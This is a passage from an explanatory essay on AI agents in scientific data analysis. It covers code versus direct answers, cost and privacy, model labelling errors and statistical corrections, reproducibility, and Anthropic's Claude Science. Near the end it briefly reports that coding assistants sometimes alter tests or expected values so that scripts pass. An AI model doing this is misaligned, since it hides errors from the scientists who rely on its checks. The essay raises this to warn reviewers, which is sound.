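The article's largest saving, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes instead from loading only the tool descriptions that the agent needs. Savings on whole tasks are smaller. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. In its example of checking 20 employees' travel spending against their budgets, a program processes more than 2,000 expense lines and returns only the two or three people who overspent to the model.

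Calling tools from code can cost more on short tasks. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports that letting Claude do this cut input tokens by about 38% on a project-management test with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service test where each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, costs rose by about 8% and scores stayed the same.

Anthropic's *Pricing* allows a rough cost estimate for the blood-pressure trial. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The estimate assumes that the code route takes three turns and uses 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens in total. Anthropic also bills for at least five minutes of container time, at 5 cents an hour once an organisation has used its free hours.

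| Getting the mean difference | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, answer only | 14,000 | 100 | 5.8 cents |
| Direct, with every subtraction written out | 14,000 | 7,600 | 20.8 cents |
| Code | 4,000 | 500 | 3.0 cents |

Code is therefore the cheapest option for this file, unlike in the invented example. For a ten-row table, a direct answer would cost about 0.3 cents and code about 3 cents. On these assumptions, the two cost the same at around 200 rows. If there are several questions about one file, direct answers become cheaper after the first, because Anthropic can cache the file and charge a twentieth of the usual input price for rereading it. Reading all 400 rows then costs about 0.3 cents.

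Using code can lengthen or shorten the wait for an answer. Starting a container and writing a program takes time, but a program that makes 20 tool calls avoids running the model again after each one. In a small test, Sezer (2025, *Code Execution with MCP*) found that code cut input tokens by 78.5% but made the average task 7% slower, at 10.4 seconds against 9.7. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) proposes running each line of a program while the model writes the next, which can hide some of the delay. Long written reasoning also takes time. When Rechtorík and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b read the raw numbers in *TimeSeriesExam*, it used 3.3 times as many tokens per question as it did with code, and 27% of its answers hit the length limit before they were complete.

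Privacy may matter more than any of these savings. Patients' notes can identify them, and UCSB Library warns researchers that uploading data to a chatbot may share it with a company that trains models on it. A program can compute the −6.3 without sending the model any patient's data. Anthropic describes software that replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before any text reaches the model, then restores the originals when the data goes to another system.

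This protection is incomplete. Printing the first five rows of trial.csv puts five nurses' notes into the context, and an error message can include the value that caused it. An average over a group of one is that person's reading. If the program runs in Anthropic's container, the file has gone to Anthropic, even if the model never reads it.

*CEDAR* (Saha Roy, Hinze and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis system that runs its programs on the user's own computer. The model receives only samples of the data and summary statistics, and for sensitive work it can also run on the user's premises. For the trial, a cautious analyst could give the agent a file of made-up patients in the same format, let it write the program, and then run that program privately on the real file. The analyst would still have to check the real data for faults that the made-up file doesn't contain.

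### Code for every number, or only when needed

One simple policy is to require code for every number that an agent reports. Nobody knows in advance which numbers will matter, and a figure from a passing remark can end up in an abstract. People also can't rely on the agent to identify the sums it will get wrong. A blanket rule is easy to enforce, since it only requires checking that each number has a program behind it. The extra cost is usually a few cents, much less than the cost of a scientist's time spent tracing a number months later. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025) takes a similar approach to a system for people who don't program. It favours restricted code that users can inspect, even though the restrictions make some tasks fail, because these users may not notice a wrong answer that arrives without an error message.

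The opposing policy is to call tools only when the model needs them. Judging by the October 2026 arithmetic test, short sums are already safe to do without tools. Each call takes time and money, and can fail. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) calls a tool call redundant when the model could have answered correctly from what it already knew. Generated code, unlike a plain answer, can also overwrite files, use up memory or leak private data, so whoever runs it has to maintain and monitor a sandbox. And if an agent writes forty tiny programs, a reviewer may give the important one no more attention than the rest.

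These are good reasons not to run code for every passing remark. But "needed" usually means that the model would otherwise get the answer wrong, and a call that doesn't change the answer can still be worth making if it lets someone else check it. In the invented example, code has the lower expected loss whenever an unnoticed error would cost more than $4, and an error in almost any number in a scientific paper would cost more than that. The policy is also hard to implement through prompts. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts that discourage tool calls also reduce the necessary ones.

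In scientific work, an agent should by default write code for every number that goes into a report and directly answer questions asked along the way. Short sums can go into the main program as extra lines, so this doesn't require forty tiny programs. Numbers that depend on judgement are an exception, because code can only count the judgements once they have been made.

### Six questions about the 400 patients

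| Question | Route |
| --- | --- |
| What is the mean difference between the groups? | Code |
| How many notes report dizziness? | Mixed |
| Did patient 003 come back for a second reading? | Direct, quoting the row |
| The trial aimed for a difference of 5 mmHg. By how much did the drug beat that? | Direct in conversation, code in a report |
| Do any of the readings look wrong? | Code, then looking at the results |
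| What was the drug group's average at week 4, according to the chart on the trial's poster? | A digitising tool |

The mean difference is the simplest case. The rule is exact once someone has decided what to do with the blanks, applying it takes 378 subtractions, and outsiders will check the result. If the trial supports an application to sell the drug, those outsiders may include the FDA, the US medicines regulator. Its guide to submitting study data has a section on software programs.

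The first question of the procedure is enough to choose the route for the dizziness count, but the later questions still affect how to do it. Because there are 400 notes, a program should keep the count. The program should also save the model's answer for each note, since a clinician will probably want to check the result.

For patient 003, the model can quote the row with its blank cell, and the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. Readers would catch nearly every error, so a program wouldn't make the answer much more reliable. If the file isn't already in the context, though, a one-line search for the patient's number uses fewer tokens than loading 400 rows.

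The comparison with the 5 mmHg target takes one subtraction, 6.3 − 5 = 1.3, and current models are unlikely to get it wrong. The greater risk is that the 6.3 will change. If the analyst later corrects three readings and the difference becomes 6.1, a program that computes both numbers will update both, but a 1.3 typed into a draft will stay there until somebody notices.

Checking whether any readings look wrong takes both exact rules and judgement. A program can list repeated patient numbers, readings outside a plausible range and patients whose pressure rose by more than 40 mmHg, but it will miss faults that nobody thought to check for. So the agent should also plot the raw readings, separated by clinic if the file records it, and a person should look at the plots before trusting the −6.3.

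The poster question is different because trial.csv has no week-4 readings. If someone still has the data behind the chart, a program should compute the average from that. If only the picture survives, a model can try to read the value from it. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, was off by less than 2% on average when the numbers were printed on the chart and by about 7% when they weren't.

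On a larger set of bar charts without printed numbers, the same model's average error was 3.8% of the largest value in the chart. If the tallest bar on the poster stands for 155 mmHg, that is an error of about 6 mmHg, nearly the whole effect of the drug. Newer models may well do better, but He and colleagues point out that users seldom notice a wrong value in the extracted table, though they easily notice a missing row.

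Reading a chart several times and taking the median improves accuracy. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) reports a relative improvement of up to 23%, and uses the spread of the readings to measure uncertainty. But as with repeated sums, the spread won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The five practitioners whom He and colleagues interviewed all preferred interactive tools such as WebPlotDigitizer. A person marks two known points on each axis and clicks the top of the bar, and the software calculates the value. This is slow for a thousand points but quick for one bar, and a second person can check the work by seeing exactly where the first one clicked.

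## Data that must be read and judged

Some questions have no exact rule that a program could apply. A sociologist sorting interview answers by theme has to decide what each speaker meant. Someone extracting findings from 300 papers has to decide whether "a trend towards improvement" counts as an effect, and someone describing photographs of a rash has to decide where redness begins. These tasks call for the mixed route, in which a model judges each item and a program keeps count.

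### Why a search for "dizz" fails

The seven-line program found "dizz" in 41 of the trial's 400 notes. Suppose a clinician then reads all 400 and finds that 40 patients reported dizziness. The totals differ by only one, but a note-by-note comparison (with invented numbers) shows many more errors.

| | Note contains "dizz" | Note doesn't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient reported dizziness | 22 | 18 | 40 |
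| Patient did not | 19 | 341 | 360 |
| Total | 41 | 359 | 400 |

The 19 false matches are notes like "Denies dizziness", and the 18 misses are notes like "Room spins when she gets up". The two kinds of error happen to almost cancel in the total. At a clinic where nurses wrote down every denial, the same search would count far too many patients.

Adding rules would fix only some of the program's errors. The program could also look for "spins" and "woozy", and skip any note containing "denies" or "no dizz". But it would still count a patient whose mother has dizzy spells, and skip one who "denies headache, dizzy since Monday". A language model can usually handle such notes because it takes the whole sentence into account.

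A labelling method's sensitivity is the share of true cases it finds, and its specificity is the share of other items it correctly leaves out. The search has a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 95%. A model with the same specificity and a sensitivity of 90% would be a much better method.

### The mixed route, step by step

The analyst begins by writing down what counts as dizziness. Does feeling faint count? What about a dizzy spell before the first dose? The answers go into a fixed prompt, which asks for a label (yes, no or unclear) and the words in the note that support it. A program then sends the notes to the model one at a time:

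```python
rows = []
for patient, note in zip(df["patient"], df["note"]):
    reply = ask_model(MODEL, PROMPT, note)
    rows.append({"patient": patient, "label": reply["label"],
                 "words": reply["words"], "model": MODEL,
                 "prompt": "v1"})

labels = pd.DataFrame(rows)
labels.to_csv("labels.csv", index=False)
print((labels["label"] == "yes").sum())
```

Here `ask_model` stands for a short function that calls the model and returns its reply in an agreed format. MODEL holds the exact version of the model, and PROMPT holds the text of the instructions, which the analyst saves in a file of its own. Because each note gets a separate call, one note can't affect the label of another. The saved file looks like this:

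| patient | label | words | model | prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 001 | yes | Dizzy on standing | (exact version) | v1 |
| 002 | no | No complaints | (exact version) | v1 |
| 004 | no | Denies dizziness | (exact version) | v1 |
| 005 | yes | Room spins | (exact version) | v1 |

Before counting, the program should check that there are 400 rows, that every label is one of the three allowed, and that the supporting words appear in the note. A person should review any note that fails a check or that the model labels "unclear". The 400 calls would cost about 56 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's late-2026 prices, assuming 200 input tokens and 30 output tokens per note.

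The same design works for papers and images with small changes. For a paper, the model copies the sentence that reports the result and records its page number. For an image, the model can give the coordinates of the area it relied on, and the program can save that part of the picture next to the label.

With these files, a reader can see exactly what the analyst asked, look up any patient, change a label they disagree with and redo the count without calling a model. False positives are easy to find because they are all among the notes labelled "yes", but missed cases take longer because they could be anywhere in the other notes.

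The supporting words in the file come from the note, but they may not be what led the model to its label, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its calculation. The file also can't show whether the definition was sensible, whether the analyst tried five other prompts first, or whether the model would give the same labels on another run.

### Reading all the notes at once

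Pasting all 400 notes into the context and asking for the count would be simpler. *Oolong* tests models on this kind of total over long texts, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on it fell as the texts grew. Its synthetic half combines short texts that are easy to label, with questions such as how many belong to a given category. A wrong number gets partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer of 43 when the correct count is 40 scores 0.42.

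To find out whether judging or counting caused the errors, the researchers wrote the correct label next to every item and asked again. Scores for the four models they tested rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. The models lost most of their points in finding the relevant items and adding them up, which a program does without error. This is strong evidence for leaving only the judgement to the model.

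Other tests of counting had similar results. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models without written reasoning counted items in passages of about 1,000 tokens. Median accuracy was 100% for three items, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but long passages with many items still caused errors. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested whether systems could count how many times something had happened in a log. Reading the log gave the right count every time for 16 events but only 57% of the time for 62 events, while a system that counted in code stayed at 100%.

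More recent models have not solved the problem. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave GPT-5.4 whole documents from the synthetic half of *Oolong*. It scored 72% on documents of 10,000 tokens, slightly shorter than trial.csv, and 48% at 320,000 tokens. These scores are rough because the test had only 30 questions per length. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the best models, so current models may well score higher.

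### Letting the model write the loop

In the dizziness program, a person decided to give each note its own call, but a recursive language model makes such decisions itself. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the input in a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its opening words and a way to access it. The model then writes code that inspects parts of the input and can call a language model on any of them, in a loop if necessary, storing the replies in variables. Only a shortened version of the printed output goes back into the main model's context, so the input can be far longer than the context.

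On 50 *Oolong* questions with inputs of 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44% when it read everything directly and 56% as a recursive model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini reading the parts. The average cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.43. When Zhang and colleagues removed the ability to call a model from code, the score fell to 36%. They saw another model resort to keyword searches when it couldn't make such calls, the same mistake as counting "dizz". *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes the same fallback in single agents whose documents were too long to read.

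Later tests give conflicting results on how much recursion contributes. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated the GPT-5 comparison and found a much smaller gap, 53.0% with recursion and 50.5% without. Their own system scored 65.5%. It makes eight attempts at each question and chooses between them based on agreement among the answers, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found that recursion lowered Kimi K2's score from 87% to 60%. It raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from zero to 42%, but the zero came from answers in the wrong format. Wang used only 20 questions per condition, so these results are weak evidence either way.

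The highest scores come from programs that start many agents. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose main agent writes a script that gives each item, or group of items, to a separate agent with its own tools and context. The inputs ranged from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The first three scores come from an earlier study that used the same set-up.

| Method | Model | Score on 199 questions |
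| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the whole input | GPT-5 | 59.2% |
| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | 64.4% |
| One coding agent | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| Script that starts many agents | GPT-5 | 81.4% |
| Script that starts many agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% |

For a list of known items, such as 400 notes, a loop written in advance is safer than letting the model divide up the work, because the analyst knows that every note will get exactly one call. When Sandlund let Claude Opus 4.6 divide up documents as it liked, it created so many copies of itself that a 100-question test cost more than $300, and it still counted too many items.

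Even with many agents, GPT-5 scored only 69% on questions with numerical answers. If a script did the adding, an answer was probably off by one or two because an agent had mislabelled or missed an item.

### How labelling errors change the count

Suppose the model labels the trial's notes with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It finds 36 of the 40 patients who reported dizziness, and wrongly adds 18 of the other 360. The program therefore counts 54, which is 35% too many. The false positives outnumber the misses because far more patients reported no dizziness than reported it.

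If the analyst knows the two rates, the true number follows from the count. Let N be the number of notes, T the number of true cases and C the number counted:

C = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × (N − T)

Collecting the terms with T and dividing gives:

T = (C − (1 − specificity) × N) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the trial, the corrected count is (54 − 0.05 × 400) / 0.85 = 34 / 0.85 = 40. Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests.

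The same formula would correct the keyword search's count, but it would divide by 0.50 instead of 0.85 and so magnify any error in the inputs more. The model is therefore the better instrument, even though its raw count of 54 is further from the truth than the search's 41, which was closer by luck.

The correction assumes that the rates are accurate and apply to these notes. A small error in the specificity changes the corrected count a lot. The formula gives 48 patients with an assumed specificity of 97% and 31 with 93%. If the clinician measures specificity by labelling 100 random notes, about 90 of them will report no dizziness, and an estimate from so few will typically be off by about 2.3 points. The corrected count could then easily be anywhere between 30 and 50. The formula also corrects only the total and can't identify which labels are wrong.

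Comparing the two groups also requires assuming that they have the same rate of dizziness. Suppose 27 of the 40 dizzy patients took the drug and 13 took the placebo. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect on dizziness. Researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Labels | Drug (of 200) | Placebo (of 200) | Difference | p-value |
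| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 27 | 13 | 7.0 points | 0.02 |
| Model, same error rates in both groups | 33 | 21 | 6.0 points | 0.08 |
| Model, specificity 92% on drug, 98% on placebo | 38 | 15 | 11.5 points | 0.0007 |

If the model's error rates are the same in both groups, its mistakes shrink the difference between them, and a real side effect is no longer statistically significant. Unequal error rates exaggerate the difference. This could happen if nurses wrote more about low blood pressure and unsteadiness in the drug group, and the model counted some of those notes as dizziness. The total count would hardly change, so checking it would not reveal the errors.

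### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. The name comes from p-hacking, which is trying one analysis after another until a result is significant, but LLM hacking also includes honest mistakes.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets that already had reliable labels, mostly from people. One task was to mark sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the same texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with the original labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted an error whenever the conclusion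 changed.

| Error | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- |
| Finds a difference where the original labels show none | 26% |
| Finds none where the original labels show one | 32% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

The overall risk is the average of the first rate and the sum of the other two. It was 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

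Errors were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05. More accurate labels generally reduced errors, but in one task a model's labels were 93% accurate and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors were no less common in tasks where people agreed with each other.

Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%.

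These rates probably don't apply directly to the best models of late 2026. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier and limited each reply to 20 tokens, too few for written reasoning. The measure is also strict, since a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as an error even though the evidence has barely changed. But the researchers removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so real labelling jobs may be harder.

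Better models reduce accidental errors, but an analyst can still choose the prompt that gives the answer they prefer. The labels saved from the final run won't show whether this happened. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompts before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

### Adding a hand-labelled sample

An analyst can also measure the model's error on the data at hand. Suppose the clinician labels 100 of the 400 notes, chosen at random, and finds 10 dizzy patients. The model labelled 13 of the same notes "yes", nine of them correctly. It therefore overcounted by 3 in 100, or 12 in 400, so the corrected total is 54 − 12 = 42.

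*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this basic idea into a method for averages, regressions and other statistics. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model, though a bad model makes them wider. In this example the 95% interval is roughly 42 ± 15, compared with 40 ± 20 from the clinician's 100 labels alone. The clinician would have to label about 150 notes to do as well without the model.

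Design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies a similar correction to each note, so that the analyst can use the results in a regression. Every note starts with the model's label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the clinician has also labelled the note, the method subtracts the model's label from the clinician's, divides the difference by the note's chance of selection, and adds the result to the model's label. Here that chance was one in four, so a note that the model wrongly labelled "yes" gets 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. That value is odd for one patient, but the 400 values add up to 42. They also allow a fair comparison of drug and placebo when the model's error rates differ between the groups.

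The method had little bias across 18 labelling tasks. It requires that all the documents are available from the start, that each has a known chance of being selected, and that the hand labels are accurate. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) covers the case where the hand labels also contain mistakes.

Two refinements can improve the final estimate without more human work. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's stated confidence to send people more of the items it is likely to get wrong, then adjusts for the uneven sampling. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only the most likely label, can make the estimate more precise. Those probabilities are therefore worth saving in labels.csv if the model provides them.

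Baumann and colleagues also tested several of these remedies. Replacing some model labels with human ones left false positives at 30–38%. With 100 human labels, the confidence-based method reduced them to about 5%, but the corrections could raise the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels worked best on average, with an overall risk of about 20%.

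For the blood-pressure trial, the clinician should probably read every note. At 15 seconds a note, 400 notes take less than two hours. The model can serve as a second reader, and the clinician can recheck the notes where the two disagree. Reading 40,000 notes would take about 170 hours, so a corrected estimate from a random sample of several hundred becomes much more attractive.

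## What makes an analysis checkable

Because the program saved a label for every note, a clinician can check the dizziness count without calling a model again. The rest of an analysis needs a similar record of every step from the original file to the sentence in the report. Scientists worked out most of what belongs in that record before AI agents existed, but researchers who rerun published code usually find much of the record missing.

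### What to keep

| Item | In the trial | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched raw data | trial.csv as the clinics sent it | Nobody can tell whether a blank was always blank |
| One script that runs from start to finish | The program that computes −6.3 | Steps done by hand leave no trace |
| Software versions | The exact versions of Python and its packages | The script crashes or behaves differently in two years |
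| Random seeds | The number that starts any random draws | A small mismatch could be chance or a mistake |
| A log | Everything the program printed, including warnings | Nobody sees that the program left out 22 patients |
| Saved results with named keys | A file of labelled numbers | A reader mistakes one number for another |
| Text that takes its numbers from those results | A sentence with gaps that the program fills | An old number stays in the draft after a correction |

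Most of this list comes from *Ten Simple Rules for Reproducible Computational Research* (Sandve, Nekrutenko and colleagues, 2013). Its minimum standard is that researchers should be able to reproduce their own results. *The five pillars of computational reproducibility* (Ziemann, Poulain and Bora, 2023) covers many of the same points and adds written documentation.

The raw file has to stay as it arrived because every later check starts from it. If an agent fills the blanks in trial.csv with zeros and saves it under the same name, nobody could find the mistake from the files, even if the script that follows is flawless. A careful analyst makes the raw file read-only and records its checksum, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single character.

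*Computational reproducibility*, a 2026 guide in Nature Human Behaviour, recommends scripting everything from reading the raw data to producing the final tables, rather than filtering in a spreadsheet or renaming files by hand. Agents create a further problem because they often run many short pieces of code in one session, and the last piece may depend on a variable from an earlier piece that the agent has since rewritten. Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with its output and explanations, have the same weakness because people can run the pieces in any order. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* notes that this order can change the results. An agent can avoid the problem by writing one final script and running it in a new session on the raw file.

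The command `pip freeze` lists every installed Python package with its version number. A container image is safer because it saves a copy of the whole software environment, and old versions can become hard to find.

A seed is a number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. The trial analysis needs one if the analyst estimates the margin of error by redrawing patients 5,000 times. With the same seed and software, a second run should match the first exactly. Without a seed, the two runs will differ slightly, and Sandve and colleagues point out that it is hard to conclude anything from an approximate match. The seed controls only the program's random draws, so another agent given the same question may still write a different program.

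The log shows what happened during the run. Sandve and colleagues also recommend saving intermediate results, such as a list of the 22 excluded patients, because browsing them can reveal mistakes that aren't visible in the final number.

Results need names because one analysis produces many similar numbers. If the groups' second readings alone differ by −6.1 mmHg, a reader of an unlabelled printout could easily mistake that difference for the −6.3.

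The conversation with the agent is also worth keeping, though rules written in 2013 don't cover it. If the agent tried five ways of handling missing values and kept one, the final script shows only that one, so the saved conversation is where a reader can find the other four and their results.

### How often shared code runs

In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) collected notebooks from the code that accompanies biomedical papers and tried to rerun them automatically.

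| Stage | Notebooks |
| --- | --- |
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed their required packages in a standard file | 15,817 |
| All the listed packages installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the original results | 879 |

Listing a notebook's packages wasn't enough to make its results reproducible. Installation failed for about a third of the notebooks that listed their packages. Only 12% of the notebooks whose packages installed ran to the end, and more than a quarter of those gave different results from the saved ones.

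Code in R, a language popular with statisticians, often fails too. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran about 9,000 R files from Harvard's public data repository, and 74% failed. After software fixed common faults, such as file paths that exist only on the author's computer, 56% still failed. Of more than 2,000 sets of files, only two used renv, a tool that records package versions, and none used a library for testing code. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* reports that researchers could get all the code to run for 36 of 133 ecology papers. The most common obstacle was a missing or misnamed file.

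Code that doesn't run may still have produced a correct result, and a person can often repair it. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), teams of researchers reran the analyses in 110 articles, fixing file paths and installing missing packages. They reproduced 85% of the results. The articles came from leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and most have a data editor who checks that the results can be reproduced. The rate is probably lower elsewhere.

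*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) used a broader sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. Authors had shared data for only about 24% of them. How closely the analysts could reproduce a paper depended heavily on the materials they had.

| What the analysts had | Reproduced exactly | Reproduced at least approximately |
| --- | --- | --- |
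| Data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Data only, so they wrote new code from the paper's description | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data only, so they also rebuilt the dataset | 11.0% | 38.1% |

Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so the shared code may not explain the whole difference. Still, the middle row suggests that a written description of a method often leaves out details that affect the numbers. The same problem would arise if an agent described its analysis in a paragraph and discarded the program.

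Some journals now rerun the code before publishing. Under the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, a data editor checks compliance, partly through reproducibility checks. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, the editor's lab handles about 400 articles a year and has written 4,470 reports on roughly 2,791 manuscripts since 2019. Undergraduates with about 20 hours of training do nearly all the checks. A practical test of an agent's work is whether a trained student who never saw the conversation could get −6.3 from the files.

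AI could make such checks much less work. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built an AI-assisted workflow that gathers a paper's materials, rebuilds its software environment, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. They applied it to 384 political science studies with 3,382 statistical models, and concluded that reproducibility depends on journals both requiring authors to archive their data and verifying the results. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) describes an automated method, tested on 443 published notebooks, for rebuilding their software environments. An agent can probably repair many of the faults that stopped the earlier automated reruns. It should list every repair, because replacing a package with a newer version can change the answer.

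### A script for the 400 patients

This script does the same calculation as the earlier seven-line program and keeps more of the record.

```python
import json
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("raw/trial.csv")

# Stop if the file is not as expected.
assert len(df) == 400, f"Expected 400 rows, found {len(df)}"
assert df["patient"].is_unique, "Repeated patient number"
assert set(df["group"]) == {"drug", "placebo"}, "Unexpected group"
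assert df["before"].between(80, 250).all(), "Bad first reading"
assert df["after"].dropna().between(60, 250).all(), "Bad second reading"

# Leave out patients with no second reading, and count them.
missing = df["after"].isna()
excluded = missing.groupby(df["group"]).sum()
used = df[~missing]

# Average the changes in each group.
change = used["after"] - used["before"]
means = change.groupby(used["group"]).mean()

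results = {
    "patients_analysed": len(used),
    "excluded_drug": int(excluded["drug"]),
    "excluded_placebo": int(excluded["placebo"]),
    "mean_difference_mmhg": float(means["drug"] - means["placebo"]),
}
with open("results.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(results, f, indent=2)

print("The mean change in blood pressure differed by "
      "{mean_difference_mmhg:.1f} mmHg (drug minus placebo) in "
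      "{patients_analysed} patients. The analysis left out "
      "{excluded_drug} patients on the drug and {excluded_placebo} "
      "on placebo with no second reading.".format(**results))
```

On the trial's file, it prints:

> The mean change in blood pressure differed by -6.3 mmHg (drug minus placebo) in 378 patients. The analysis left out 14 patients on the drug and 8 on placebo who had no second reading.

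Each `assert` line checks something that must be true of the file and stops the program with a message if it isn't. The ranges for the readings are a medical judgement, so a clinician should set them.

The seven-line program printed 378 but didn't give the exclusions for each group. Those exclusions matter because 7% of the drug group dropped out, compared with 4% of the placebo group. If some of those patients left because the drug made them ill, the average for the rest could be misleading.

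The script inserts the result into the sentence, so rerunning it after a correction updates both the sentence and the results file. The sentence gives a signed difference because wording such as "the drug lowered blood pressure more" would become false if a correction reversed the result. The results file keeps the unrounded value so that a later comparison with the 5 mmHg target doesn't use a rounded number.

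Tools for writing whole papers this way have existed for years. R Markdown, for example, combines text and R code in one document. But Trisovic and colleagues found R Markdown files in only about 3% of the datasets they studied.

### Why the script should stop

The Matsen Group's *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from a computational biology lab, contrasts scientific code with a web server, which should keep running whatever its users send it. An analysis should halt at the first sign that the data differ from what its author expected, because otherwise a wrong number can reach the paper unnoticed.

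| Fault in trial.csv | Seven-line program | Longer script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file ends after 350 rows | Prints a difference for the patients that remain | Stops: "Expected 400 rows, found 350" |
| One clinic typed "Drug" with a capital | Leaves that clinic's drug patients out | Stops: "Unexpected group" |
| Someone filled the blanks with zeros | Prints about −10.3 | Stops: "Bad second reading" |
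| Someone swapped the two group labels | Prints 6.3 | Prints 6.3 |

As the last row shows, a file can meet every stated expectation and still be wrong, so someone also has to look for mistakes in code that runs normally.

According to the Matsen Group, Claude tends to write code that absorbs errors and fills in default values, because most programmers want that. If an agent's program can't find the corrected file, for instance, it might load the old one. In its standing instructions, the lab tells Claude to make the code fail immediately, with a message that states what the program expected and what it found. In the lab's example, a program that can't find the model it needs should stop instead of using the first one available.

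A failed check can waste hours if it stops a program nine hours into a ten-hour run, so checks belong at the start. A check may also need updating when the data changes for a legitimate reason. If a patient joins the trial late, someone has to change the expected number of patients from 400 to 401. That edit is useful because version control, which stores every earlier version of a file, will record it.

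An agent might make the same edit just to get the script running. The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, a neuroscientist's advice to colleagues, warns that coding assistants sometimes change tests so that they pass. A reviewer should therefore compare the expected numbers with the trial's own documents. The Matsen Group takes its expected numbers from the papers that describe the data, and an agent can't alter those papers.

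### Claude Science

Keeping all these files in order is tedious, but some products now do much of it automatically. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) announced one in June 2026. In Claude Science, an agent writes and runs code on the scientist's computer or the lab's machines. Anthropic says each figure comes with the exact code and software environment that produced it, a plain-language description of how the agent made it, and the full message history. A separate reviewer agent looks for incorrect citations, numbers it can't trace to a source, and figures that don't match their code.

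According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer compares the agent's claims with the record of what ran but doesn't rerun the analysis. Anthropic says this reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, and tells users to verify results before relying on them.

If the agent wrote −6.8 when the program had printed −6.3, comparing the report with the record of the program's output could catch the error. But if the program had filled the blanks with zeros and printed −10.3, a report of −10.3 would match the record, and someone, or another agent, would have to question the method to find the mistake.

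The evidence from users is thin so far. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, who uses Claude Science mainly for literature reviews, said it gives much more information about where each fact came from. It still made occasional mistakes, so his team had to check the reviews carefully. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, found it more transparent than ordinary Claude because it shows its code and reasons at each step.

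Stephen Francis of the University of California, San Francisco, told Mackenzie that early testers had asked for a "replication" button to make the system review its own output sceptically, and that this noticeably improved accuracy. Anthropic had given Francis and Lecoq early access, and its announcement features their work. None of the three reported a measured error rate, and the announcement gives no figure for how many errors the reviewer catches. Their comments support Anthropic's claim that the steps are easier to see, but they aren't evidence of how often a number that passes review is right.

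### Letting only a program supply the numbers

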